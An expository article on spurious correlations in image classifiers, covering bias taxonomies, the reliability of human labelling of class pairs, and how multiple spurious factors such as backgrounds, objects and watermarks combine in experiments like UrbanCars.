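Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on bias in visual datasets*, reduce the list to selection, framing and label bias. Framing bias includes capture bias and any other association that comes from how someone composed a picture or that changes its message. They treat negative set bias as a mixture of selection and label bias. They list 18 narrower types under these three headings, and many of the types belong to more than one heading. One of the 18 is "spurious correlation", which they define as a false association between a group of subjects and some other feature.

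They also describe the steps at which bias can enter: the real world, capture, editing, dissemination, data collection and the algorithm. Knowing the step helps identify who could have prevented the problem. For example, a photographer adds a copyright tag during editing, before anyone assembles a dataset, while a wrong label usually enters during data collection.

### Stereotypes

The study that sorted the DenseNet-161 pairs uses different lists of categories in its review of earlier work and in its results. The review lists four categories: co-occurring objects, backgrounds, artifacts, and biases and stereotypes. The last category, which includes associations between gender and professions, does not appear in the results.

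One likely reason is that ImageNet has hardly any classes for people. But stereotypes can also link classes of objects. Fabbrizzi and colleagues describe an audit by Dulhanty and Wong in which an automatic classifier labelled 89.33% of the people in ImageNet's "bulletproof vest" pictures as men and 82.81% of those in its "lipstick" pictures as women. Dulhanty and Wong warn that this classifier was biased. If "bulletproof vest" and another class both depended on men, someone sorting the pairs by eye would probably record a person as the co-occurring object. The pair would then count towards the 32% without being identified as a stereotype.

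Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not a statistical accident* that image datasets convey stereotypes mainly through co-occurrence. COCO, for example, associates women with kitchen tools and men with outdoor activities. On this view, a stereotype differs from other co-occurrences in what it means for the people depicted. Neither the pixels nor the strength of the correlation shows that meaning.

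The other classifications differ on where stereotypes belong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats historical biases as correlations in the world that a model perhaps shouldn't reproduce. The 2021 survey places stereotyping under framing bias. *DSAP* (2023), which compares the demographics of datasets, treats stereotypical bias as a mixture of selection and label bias, because it correlates a demographic group with the label. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sorts dataset biases by whether they concern objects, people or places, but describes the three as deeply intertwined, and a kitchen scene with a woman in it may belong to all three.

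The 2026 paper also challenges the contrast between the world and the sample. In Visual Genome, about 100,000 pictures meant to describe the visual world, Fabbrizzi and colleagues found mostly leisure activities and an American or Western point of view, while everyday labour was systematically missing. They conclude that every image dataset has a point of view and none can be fully unbiased. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could collect $P_{\text{gt}}$, but the distinction is still useful because one can compare a dataset with a particular place of use and find that only some of its correlations hold there.

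### Five cases under every classification

The table applies the classifications to five cases. The causes are the most plausible ones, and nobody has tested all of them.

| Case | Three-way scheme | Nine visible types | Origin | Causal structure | Step where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese watermark on cartons | Unnatural factor | No clear place | World-induced for web pictures, otherwise sampling-induced (accidental) | Common cause: a company advertises its cartons | Editing (framing bias) |
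| Water behind waterbirds | Shared background | Background | World-induced, but intentionally strengthened in Waterbirds | Common cause: the bird's way of life | Real world, and editing in Waterbirds |
| Monitor near a keyboard | Co-occurring object | Co-occurring objects | World-induced | Common cause: someone sets up a computer | Real world |
| Ruler beside a skin lesion | Unnatural factor | Co-occurring objects | World-induced for clinic pictures, otherwise sampling-induced (accidental) | Chain: the lesion looks suspicious, so a doctor measures it | Capture (framing bias) |
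| Tigers labelled "tiger cat" | Counted with co-occurring objects, but better kept separate | No clear place | Sampling-induced (accidental) | Common cause: the search query supplies both picture and label | Data collection (label bias) |

The three-way scheme groups the ruler with the watermark, while the nine types group it with the monitor. The ruler and monitor correlations have different origins, because a monitor usually appears with a keyboard wherever people use computers, but a ruler appears with a mole only where someone is measuring the mole.

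Backgrounds and unnatural factors can each have either origin. If someone photographed all the mugs for a dataset on one kitchen table, the table would be a sampling-induced background. A coloured patch planted by an attacker is an unnatural factor from intentional sampling, while the carton watermark may be an unnatural factor from the wider web. The terms used for spurious correlations can obscure their origin. Agarwal and colleagues attribute many spurious correlations in models such as CLIP to "dataset-specific artifacts", and include the association of zebras with grassland among them. But zebras live in grassland, so the association isn't specific to one dataset, and grassland isn't an unnatural mark.

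The causal column distinguishes the cases least, since four of the five have a common-cause structure. The specific causes are more informative than the type of structure because they differ in how quickly they can change. For example, a bird's way of life changes slowly, whereas a company can redesign its advertisements in a week.

### Detection, repair and persistence

Classifications based on what is visible in the image are the most useful for detecting spurious correlations, because each type suggests an edit that would test for it. The longer list adds edits such as recolouring a banana or rotating a chair. Knowing that a correlation is world-induced doesn't suggest an edit. Editing is also little help with the tigers, because the problem is in the labels.

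How to fix a spurious correlation depends more on the step where it enters. Correcting the labels fixes the tiger problem, and photographing every lesion with a ruler, or every lesion without one, would remove that cue from new data. When a correlation comes from the real world, there is no faulty step to correct, so developers have to find or create exceptions, such as monitors without keyboards, or change how the model learns. The visible type still matters when they create exceptions, because it determines what to edit.

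Some repairs work across these categories. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats a background as another thing that co-occurs with an object, and aims to remove the learned association from the model. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on generated pictures of many different spurious correlations, and its accuracy on correlations that were not in the training set rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. If this holds more widely, a developer may not need to classify every factor before repairing a model. However, the test set contained only about 25 original questions, and the model's overall performance fell by 14%, possibly because some of the cues it had learned to rely on less were useful.

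Whether a correlation will persist in deployment depends on its origin and cause. A world-induced correlation is more likely to persist, but only if the classifier is used in the same setting. A model that relies on rulers, for example, could fail on photographs that patients take at home. A correlation planted by an attacker is sampling-induced and absent from almost all ordinary pictures, but it will reappear whenever the attacker adds the patch to a picture.

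## Class pairs that fit more than one category

The researchers who sorted the 1,000 DenseNet-161 pairs gave each pair one cause, but they concede that their categories may oversimplify the links between classes and that a single factor rarely explains why two logits behave alike. Figures such as 32% and 12.3% therefore depend partly on which factor the sorter noticed first or thought most important.

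### What one label per pair assumes

Giving each class pair one label works only if every factor belongs to exactly one category and each dependence has a single cause. The researchers apparently counted each pair once, because they describe the total for the three unintended categories, 46.9%, as around half of the pairs.

Many factors fit two categories. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowd workers whether a visual feature was part of the labelled object, a separate object or the background. Their instructions listed flowers behind a bee and greenery behind a grasshopper as background, but flowers with a groom and a branch with a bird on it as separate objects. Each choice is reasonable, but the examples don't give a general rule for classifying flowers in other images.

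The categories also leave some factors out. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, showed crowd workers pictures from two classes that rely on the same feature inside a ResNet-50 and asked what the pictures had in common. The most common answers were about colour and shape, which can belong to an object, a background or neither. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss factors with no particular place in the picture, such as a person's gender.

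Several causes can also act on one class. Singla and Feizi examined the five most important features for each of 232 classes. Workers judged 160 of these features spurious, across 93 classes, including all five for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The five may not be separate cues, because Neuhaus and colleagues found that the top features for a class often respond to very similar pictures. Their hummingbird feeder is a more convincing example. In ImageNet, the feeder appears only in hummingbird pictures, but it has parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in pictures of bees. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched for photographs that activated the feeder component, many of the results showed red flowers and no hummingbird.

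### Fishermen, fish and reels

DenseNet-161 associated the class "reel" with two kinds of fish, "coho" (a Pacific salmon) and "barracouta" (a long, thin sea fish). The pictures with the highest "reel" and "coho" logits had fishermen in common, often in front of water, and a large share of the training pictures also showed fishermen. Given a photograph of a fisherman without a fish, the network confidently predicted a fish. Earlier work had found that predictions of "tench" depend on the fingers holding the fish. The dependence on fishermen is broader, since it also appears in pictures where no fingers are visible.

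A fisherman is a person and a separate object, and also part of the background if "background" means everything outside the fish. The water is background under any definition. The reel is the labelled object in the "reel" class and a co-occurring object in the "coho" class, so a high "reel" logit is partly correct when a "coho" picture shows a rod and reel.

The photograph without a fish is good evidence that the network can predict a fish from the rest of the scene. However, it is a single example, and it doesn't show how much the fisherman, the water and the fishing tackle each contributed to the prediction. The researchers attribute the link mainly to the fishermen, which is plausible but untested.

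"Coho" and "barracouta" probably share this dependence with each other as well. Because both are fish, the pair should have a low contrast score and would be unlikely to reach the person doing the sorting. If it did, "natural resemblance" would be a correct label, but it would not show that both classes depend on fishermen.

### The child as an artifact

The researchers discuss the child in the rocking chair under artifacts, along with the Chinese watermarks. They define artifacts as secondary objects with no meaningful link to the class, so an artifact differs from a co-occurring object only in whether the association makes sense. Children are obviously connected to diapers but less so to rocking chairs, so the same child would be a co-occurring object for the diaper class and an artifact for the rocking chair class.

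It seems better to call the child a co-occurring object for both, because the child was in front of the camera and children sit in rocking chairs. Singla and Feizi's instructions list a baby in a bassinet, a very similar case, as a separate object. "Bassinet" is also one of the eight classes that DenseNet-161 associated with "diaper".

The choice of category matters most for the smallest one, unnatural factors. The researchers do not say which category they put the eight "diaper" pairs in, or whether all eight were among the 1,000. If all eight were, moving them from co-occurring objects to unnatural factors would reduce the first category by 2.5%, from 320 pairs to 312, but increase the second by 31%, from 26 to 34.

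### Who made the judgements

The sorting took about 11 seconds per pair, or roughly half a second for each of the twenty pictures (the top ten for each class). The researchers do not report how many people sorted the pairs or how often two people would have chosen the same category.

Neuhaus and colleagues' first labeller worked even faster, at about 4.5 seconds per component, but only had to decide whether the component was spurious. A second person then checked the 337 components the first had marked as spurious and rejected 15. This check catches false alarms but not omissions, because the second person didn't check the components the first had passed over.

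Singla and Feizi had five workers judge each of their 1,160 features and give reasons for their answers. The workers saw the five pictures that activated the feature most, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, as well as a definition of the class and example pictures. A feature counted as spurious if most of the workers chose either "separate object" or "background". If two workers chose "separate object", two chose "background" and one chose "main object", the feature would count as spurious by four votes to one, although those four were evenly split over what kind of spurious feature it was.

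The wording of the question also changed workers' answers. Singla and Feizi first defined a feature as spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Under this definition, workers called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. Singla and Feizi then asked instead whether the feature was part of the object.

They report no measure of agreement between workers. Their 95% figure comes from a second study, in which, for 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing across a larger set of pictures. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found a confirmation rate of 96.5% for core features and 86.8% for spurious ones. Spurious features therefore seem harder to identify consistently, even before anyone sorts them into kinds.

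Wong and colleagues also used five workers per case, for 1,000 class pairs in each of two versions of their network. They kept cases with at least three answers and took a majority vote weighted by the workers' confidence, again without reporting agreement. A clear advantage of their question was that workers judged separately for each class whether the shared pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. This suits cases like one in *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), where a single feature responds to flowers, which are the object in "daisy" but not in "monarch butterfly". However, "surroundings" included both the pillow on a chair and the road under a car, so the answers can't be used to separate co-occurring objects from backgrounds.

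Some researchers still rely on their own judgement to decide whether an attribute belongs to an object. For *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), they looked at five pictures per class and consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT before deciding. They could also answer "unsure", which keeps doubtful cases out of the spurious group.

### Measuring agreement

To test the DenseNet-161 categories, two people would have to sort the same pairs independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, but both approve almost everything, so chance alone would produce agreement on 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

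$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. In the example, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two people sorted the 1,000 pairs and each used the four groups (objects, backgrounds, unnatural factors and everything else) as often as the original count did. The agreement expected by chance would be

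$$p_e = 0.320^2 + 0.123^2 + 0.026^2 + 0.531^2 \approx 0.40 .$$

If they agreed on 800 pairs, kappa would be about 0.67. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes a simpler definition, in which each rater picks every category with equal probability. With four categories, $p_e$ would be 0.25 and kappa would rise to 0.73.

Kappa can be high even when people completely disagree about a rare category. If each person marked 26 pairs as unnatural factors, with no overlap, and they agreed on every other pair, they would disagree on only 52 pairs and kappa would be 0.91. A useful test would therefore report agreement for each category.

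*SatoyamaCT* (2026), which presents a dataset of night-time wildlife photographs from Japan, reports such a test. Two people labelled the same 1,000 image crops using 13 categories and agreed on 77.7%, with a kappa of 0.687. On only the 639 crops with species labels, leaving out "unknown" and false detections, agreement rose to 94.8% and kappa to 0.900. The most common disagreement, in 50 cases, was between "unknown" and "sika deer". Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether the picture showed enough to decide. The same could easily happen with a fisherman by a lake. A second sorting of the DenseNet-161 pairs would take only about three more hours.

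### Why single labels are still useful

A single label is quick to assign and suggests which repair to try first. If that repair fails, the label was wrong or incomplete, and little time has been lost. For "reel" and "coho", someone who chose "co-occurring object" would start by erasing the fisherman. If the two classes were still linked, the water or the tackle would be the likely cause.

The order of the two largest categories is also fairly robust. Backgrounds would overtake co-occurring objects only if at least 99 of the 320 object pairs, nearly a third, moved to the background category. A few careless judgements could not cause that, but it is possible if many pairs share both an object and a scene.

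A reasonable compromise is to sort all the pairs quickly and then return to the suspicious ones. Spending a minute on each of the 469 unintended pairs would take less than eight hours.

### Several labels or a strength for each factor

The simplest alternative is to record every factor that a pair shares. Answering yes or no for each of the three factors gives eight possible results, instead of the four that a single label allows (one of the factors, or none). The percentages would no longer add up to 100, since a pair could count towards both objects and backgrounds.

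*MM-SPUBENCH* partly addresses this problem by allowing up to two of its nine types per picture. For example, the paper attributes CLIP's confusion of a sandal with a measuring cup or a hair clip to both shape and orientation. Two labels would also cover a fisherman by the water. But they don't show which factor matters more, and a limit of two is arbitrary when a picture has three factors.

Another alternative is to give each factor a strength. Wang and colleagues measure how strongly the spurious cues for class $c$ are present in picture $x$:

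$$\text{spuriosity}(x, c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}} .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of features that people judged spurious for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ on the picture, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are that feature's mean and standard deviation over the class. Suppose "coho" has one feature for fishermen and one for water. A picture that is 2 standard deviations above average on fishermen and 1 below on water scores 0.5, as does a picture that is 0.5 above on both. To compare causes, one would have to keep the terms separate instead of averaging them.

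A cue can be prominent in a picture without affecting the network much, so Wang and colleagues also compared accuracy on pictures with high and low spuriosity. All 89 models they tested did worse overall when the usual cues were weak. In some classes the models did better when the cues were weak, because the cue was more strongly correlated with another class. The high-spuriosity pictures in those classes were often mislabelled or showed several objects.

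Singla and Feizi measured each feature's effect by adding noise to the region it highlighted. For "water ouzel", adding noise to the regions of two background features lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 15.4 and 16.9 percentage points. The two regions were similarly important, which a single "background" label would not show.

Measuring a cue's strength also requires simpler human judgements, because people only need to say whether the cue is present. *SpurLens* uses an object detector for this step and measures how much a model's accuracy differs between pictures with and without the cue. For 20 combinations of object and cue, the researchers repeated the measurement with human labels, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.988. The detector and the people agreed on 92.5% of individual pictures from COCO and 89.4% from ImageNet, but their disagreements had little effect on the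 measured strengths.

The strength of a cue's effect is harder to interpret when the cue usually appears with another. If most fishermen in the pictures stand by water, a comparison of pictures with and without fishermen also compares pictures with and without water, so the measured effect of the fishermen includes the effect of the water. Separating the two requires pictures of fishermen away from water and of water without fishermen, which may be rare in the training data.

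## How several spurious factors combine in one classifier

Li and colleagues, who found the carton watermark, also built UrbanCars, an artificial dataset in which two spurious factors vary separately. In their experiments, the two factors together caused far more errors than tests of each alone would suggest.

### Cars, backgrounds and second objects

Each UrbanCars picture has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a second object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The scene is either urban, like an alley or a crosswalk, or rural, like a forest road. The second object is typical of either the city, like a fire hydrant or stop sign, or the country, like a cow or horse.

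In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the object. Li and colleagues assigned the two independently within each type of car, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the pictures. Two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with standard training, with urban and country cars combined.

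| Background | Object | Training pictures (of 8,000) | Accuracy | Points below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 7,220 | About 99% | None |
| Does not match | Matches | 380 | 82.3% | 15.3 |
| Matches | Does not match | 380 | 86.4% | 11.2 |
| Does not match | Does not match | 20 | 28.4% | 69.2 |

The average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.6%. If the losses from the two mismatches simply added up, accuracy on pictures with both would be 26.5 points lower. It was 69.2 points lower, at 28.4%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

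In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) rebuilt UrbanCars and trained new networks on it. The losses were 8.3 points for the background, 10.1 for the object and 61.4 for both. The background now mattered slightly less than the object, but the joint loss again exceeded the sum of the separate losses, this time by 43 points.

### Treating one factor at a time

Developers who want a network to rely less on spurious factors often have labels for only one of them. Li and colleagues tested what happens in this case. One of their methods, SUBG, discards training pictures until all the groups it has labels for are the same size. With object labels only, it almost eliminated the loss from an uncommon object, but the loss from an uncommon background grew from 15.4 points to 60.2. (The starting figure differs slightly from 15.3 because they used different labels to decide when to stop training.)

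| Labels that SUBG used | Average accuracy | Uncommon background | Uncommon object | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues tried four methods that use labels, each with background labels only and with object labels only. In all eight cases, the loss from the unlabelled factor grew. They compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Retraining only the last layer caused the smallest increases, from 11.3 to 13.6 points for the object and from 15.4 to 19.1 for the background.

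Using labels for both factors solved this problem, but SUBG's average accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because balancing all eight groups would leave only about 80 training pictures. The other three methods still averaged about 90% with both sets of labels.

Methods that guess the groups had similar trouble, because the network learns the two factors at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, one such method, uses a briefly trained network to find pictures that go against a shortcut. When Li and colleagues used the network from the first pass, the background loss fell from 15.3 to 4.2 points, but the object loss rose from 11.2 to 24.7. When they used the network from the second pass, the background loss instead rose to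 21.5 points and the object loss fell to 6.8.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures, so that it would rely less on texture. This reduced the accuracy lost on pictures with unfamiliar textures from 69.4 points to 64.0. But adding the carton watermark to test pictures of cartons then raised accuracy by 36 points instead of 30, which suggests the model relied more on the watermark. They point out that changing a picture's texture can leave the watermark as visible as before, or make it more visible. However, the 6-point difference amounts to only three of the 50 carton pictures. Across all classes, the accuracy lost by adding the watermark rose only from 25.4 points to 25.9.

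Li and colleagues reduced a classifier's reliance on several spurious factors at once by training a separate last layer for each type of altered picture. Another part of the network estimates which type of alteration a new picture shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, while average accuracy was 96.7%. The method doesn't need labels for the spurious factors in each picture, but someone must know in advance which factors to alter.

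### Adding and subtracting evidence

Alavi explains these patterns with a simple model. A picture has one core feature and several spurious factors, and each of them either agrees with the correct label or points to the other one. If a feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, its strength as evidence is its log-odds,

$$\lambda(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A feature that agrees half the time has a strength of zero, and the strength grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

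Suppose that the two labels are equally common and that, once the label is known, the features are independent of each other. The probability of any combination of features is then the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the evidence for the correct label is

$$M = \lambda(p_{\text{core}}) + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} \lambda(p_j) - \sum_{\text{reversed}} \lambda(p_j).$$

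$M$ is the margin for a picture in which the core feature is right, and the classifier answers correctly if $M$ is positive. Alavi proves that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, learns exactly these strengths from unlimited data. Training on pictures with a randomised factor reduces that factor's strength to zero, so it drops out of both sums.

As an example, take a core feature that agrees with the label 93% of the time, a background that agrees 95% of the time and a watermark that agrees 90% of the time. Their strengths are 2.59, 2.94 and 2.20. If only the background is reversed, the margin is

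$$2.59 - 2.94 + 2.20 = 1.84$$

(from unrounded strengths), and the classifier is right. If developers then remove the watermark's influence, the margin for the same picture becomes 2.59 − 2.94, or −0.36 from unrounded strengths, and the classifier is wrong.

| Reversed in the picture | Neither factor removed | Watermark removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.73 | +5.53 | +4.78 | +2.59 |
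| Background | +1.84 | −0.36 | +4.78 | +2.59 |
| Watermark | +3.33 | +5.53 | +0.39 | +2.59 |
| Both | −2.55 | −0.36 | +0.39 | +2.59 |

Removing the watermark's influence thus creates an error on pictures with a reversed background, although the lowest margin improves from −2.55 to −0.36. In general, removing a factor of strength $s_j$ turns a correct answer into an error if the factor supported the right label and

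$$0 < M \le s_j .$$

The images with the lowest margin are always those in which every remaining factor is reversed. Removing any factor raises that margin, so doing so can never lower worst-group accuracy in this model.

Developers do not always need to remove every factor, because all the groups are safe once the core feature is stronger than the remaining factors combined. In the example, the core feature has a strength of 2.59. Removing the background is enough because the remaining strength is 2.20, but removing only the watermark leaves 2.94. Developers who can treat only some factors should therefore start with the strongest.

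The same example shows why accuracy losses aren't additive. Any two of the three features outweigh the third, so the classifier gives whichever answer at least two of them indicate. Suppose the core feature is wrong in 7% of test pictures, as in training. When the background and watermark both agree with the label, the classifier is always right. When one of them is reversed, the classifier is right only if the core feature is, so its accuracy is 93%. When both are reversed, it is always wrong. Reversing either one alone therefore lowers accuracy by 7 points, but reversing both lowers it by 100. UrbanCars has the same pattern in a milder form.

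If the training data contain no exceptions to a correlation, its log-odds are infinite and the formula no longer applies. Alavi shows that training then approaches a linear classifier in which the strengths still add and subtract, but each strength is the squared size of the feature in the input. A large, easily detected factor is then stronger than a small one, even if both predict the label perfectly. This fits the preference for larger shapes that Hermann and colleagues found.

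### Lost support or greater reliance

The loss can grow after treatment even if the network relies no more on the other factor than before. In the example, the background has a strength of 2.94 both before and after the watermark is removed. The new error appears because the watermark no longer compensates for a misleading background.

The SUBG results partly fit this explanation. If SUBG removes a factor's influence, accuracy should not depend on whether that factor matches the car. With object labels, accuracy on pictures with an uncommon background was 32.9% when the object matched and 30.7% when it didn't. With background labels, accuracy on pictures with an uncommon object was 56.2% when the background matched and 56.8% when it didn't. Accuracy on pictures where neither factor matched also rose, as the explanation predicts, in all eight cases where Li and colleagues used labels for a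 single factor.

A rough calculation can separate lost support from greater reliance. Suppose the margins of different pictures follow a bell curve, which the object shifts up or down by a fixed amount. Without the object's influence, accuracy on pictures with an uncommon background should then be about 57%. The actual accuracy was 32.9%, so the network probably relied more on the background or had become worse at recognising cars. The latter is plausible because SUBG with object labels would train on only about 800 pictures. For background labels, the same calculation predicts 61% accuracy on pictures with an uncommon object, and the actual figure was about 56%. Lost support could therefore explain most of the increase in that case.

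CutMix, a general training method, pastes part of one training picture into another. On UrbanCars, it reduced the accuracy drop caused by an uncommon object from 11.2 to 4.8 points but increased the drop caused by an uncommon background from 15.3 to 45.0. Accuracy on pictures with both mismatches fell from 28.4% to 10.1%. Lost support can't explain this fall, because removing a factor can't lower the worst case in Alavi's model. CutMix must have strengthened the background's influence or weakened the car's.

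### Tests on deep networks

The proofs concern linear classifiers, so Alavi also tested the rule on deep networks. In one experiment, Alavi added four factors to each of the very small cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each factor matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 with standard training got 99.2% of ordinary test pictures right, but 0% of those in the worst group.

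To test whether the effects add, Alavi measured how much reversing each factor alone changed the network's margin on each picture. Adding these changes gives a predicted margin for any combination of reversed factors, and the share of pictures with a positive predicted margin is the predicted accuracy. Across all combinations, predicted accuracy matched actual accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.996. The $R^2$ was still 0.971 when the predictions used one average effect per factor instead of a separate effect for each picture.

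Alavi also trained networks with every possible set of treated factors, from none to all four, and compared accuracy in each of the 16 groups before and after treating one more factor. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of these 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly treated factor had supported the right answer and another untreated factor was reversed, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. Treating all four factors raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%.

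Treating one more factor lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups of pictures where the network no longer responded to any of the reversed factors, mostly when Alavi treated the last factor. This contradicted the prediction that further treatment would do no harm in these groups, because the core feature and any remaining factors all support the right answer. The prediction assumed that the core feature always leads to the right answer, but the animal alone was enough for only about 73% accuracy in this network. The added factors had been leading the network to the right answer on some pictures where it misread the animal. The worked example shows a similar loss, since removing both factors lowers accuracy from 100% to 93% on pictures where neither misleads.

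In a second experiment, Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes, as in Waterbirds, and added a semi-transparent watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK" to some of the pictures. The background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time, as in the worked example. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Factor treated | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
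|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | Not affected by the watermark in theory | 85.8% |
| Background | Not affected by the background in theory | 93.5% | 93.4% |

Treating only the watermark lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on pictures where only the background was reversed, and treating only the background lowered it by 3.8 points on pictures where only the watermark was reversed. Worst-group accuracy still improved in both cases, and treating both factors raised it to 98.2%. These drops in accuracy were much smaller than those in the cat and dog pictures, probably because the ImageNet training had made the network better at recognising the animal itself.

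Retraining only the last layer, a repair that takes little compute, gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on the bird photographs but only 19.0% on the cats and dogs. According to Alavi, the cat and dog network, which had not been pretrained, never learned to represent the animals well. Retraining the last layer can't recover core features that the earlier layers don't compute.

### Why separate accuracy tests can mislead

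These results support sorting spurious factors into separate categories. If each factor has its own effect on the margin, researchers can measure the effect of a background or a watermark by itself and add it to the others. The drop in accuracy from one factor is a less useful measure, because it also depends on what else in the picture supports the right answer. In the same network trained on UrbanCars, an uncommon object lowers accuracy by 11.2 points when the background matches the car, and by 53.9 points (from 82.3% to 28.4%) when it doesn't.

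With enough factors, testing one at a time can miss all of them. Alavi added four more factors to the cat and dog pictures, making eight, then changed one at a time and counted how many predictions changed. In three of five runs, this test detected none of them, because the other seven factors kept the predictions the same. Measuring changes in the margin instead revealed all eight.

Partial treatment was also riskier with eight factors. When Alavi treated four of them and then tested pictures in which only some of the other four were reversed, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. The network had learned to ignore the four treated factors but not similar ones, and the treated factors no longer offset those that misled it.

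### Adding a second factor to the training pictures

Adding a second factor to the training data can make the first seem less harmful. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on versions of ImageNet-9 with only the object, with natural backgrounds, with watermarks, or with both. Each class had its own watermark, a word such as "copyright" or "private" that varied in size, colour and position. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

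Networks trained on objects alone did best overall, and those trained with backgrounds did worst. Networks trained with both backgrounds and watermarks usually scored between those trained with only one of the two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the watermark makes a network rely less on the background, which they consider the stronger shortcut. They also suggest that the network may learn the association between the two factors as a third shortcut.

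The additive rule offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the strengths are those in the worked example, the core feature is always right in the test pictures, and each spurious factor agrees with the label half the time. A classifier trained with only the background as a spurious factor is wrong whenever the background is reversed, so its accuracy is 50%. A classifier trained with only the watermark is always right. A classifier trained with both is wrong only when both are reversed, so its accuracy is 75%, although the background has the same strength as before. An in-between result therefore doesn't show that the network relies less on the background.

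The result doesn't contradict UrbanCars either, because the two studies compare different things. Li and colleagues trained one network with both factors and compared its accuracy when one or both were misleading, while Zhao and colleagues compared networks trained with different factors. For a vision transformer trained with both, Zhao and colleagues report 77.1% accuracy with random backgrounds, 73.6% with random watermarks and 74.2% with both, so combining them caused no large additional loss. However, they describe all three test sets as variants of ImageNet-9's pictures with random backgrounds, so the set with random watermarks may also have unusual backgrounds.

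The number of classes may also matter. UrbanCars has only two, so a misleading background and a misleading object always favour the same wrong answer. ImageNet-9 has nine, so a misleading background may favour "fish" while the watermark favours "vehicle". If each factor favoured one of the eight wrong classes at random, both would favour the same one only one time in eight. The joint loss in UrbanCars is therefore probably close to a worst case, and it may be smaller in a classifier with 1,000 classes.

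Zhao and colleagues also propose a fix that doesn't require knowing the spurious factors. They train one network with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, then train a second to imitate it while randomly hiding some of the positions the second can attend to. Accuracy rose to 80.2% with random backgrounds, 80.4% with random watermarks and 78.7% with both. The last figure may be the lowest because a single patch of the image can contain information about both factors.

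### How a factor spreads through the network

An object and its background occupy different parts of an UrbanCars picture, but their effects don't stay in separate parts of the network. In *Inference Dynamics*, researchers traced each factor from layer to layer. They ran a network on a picture $x$ and on a copy $x^{\setminus q}$ without the factor $q$. At one layer at a time, they took the network's values at the factor's original location and replaced them with the values from the copy. They then measured how much of the factor's effect this removed:

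$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})},$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the class that the network originally predicted and $z_{l,c}$ is the same logit after the replacement at layer $l$.

Suppose the "country car" logit is 8 with a cow in the picture and 5 without it. If replacing the values at the cow's location in an early layer lowers the logit to 5.6, then $W_l$ is 0.8, meaning the replacement removes most of the cow's effect. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the logit only to 7.7, then $W_l$ is 0.1, because information about the cow has already spread to other locations.

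The researchers call this stage lock-in and define it as a $W_l$ of 0.2 or less for three layers in a row. On UrbanCars, it occurred in 86.2% of cases for a ResNet-50 and 89.4% for a vision transformer, typically a little over 60% of the way through the network. They included only cases in which removing the factor lowered the logit by at least 0.5, so these percentages don't apply to factors that the network mostly ignores.

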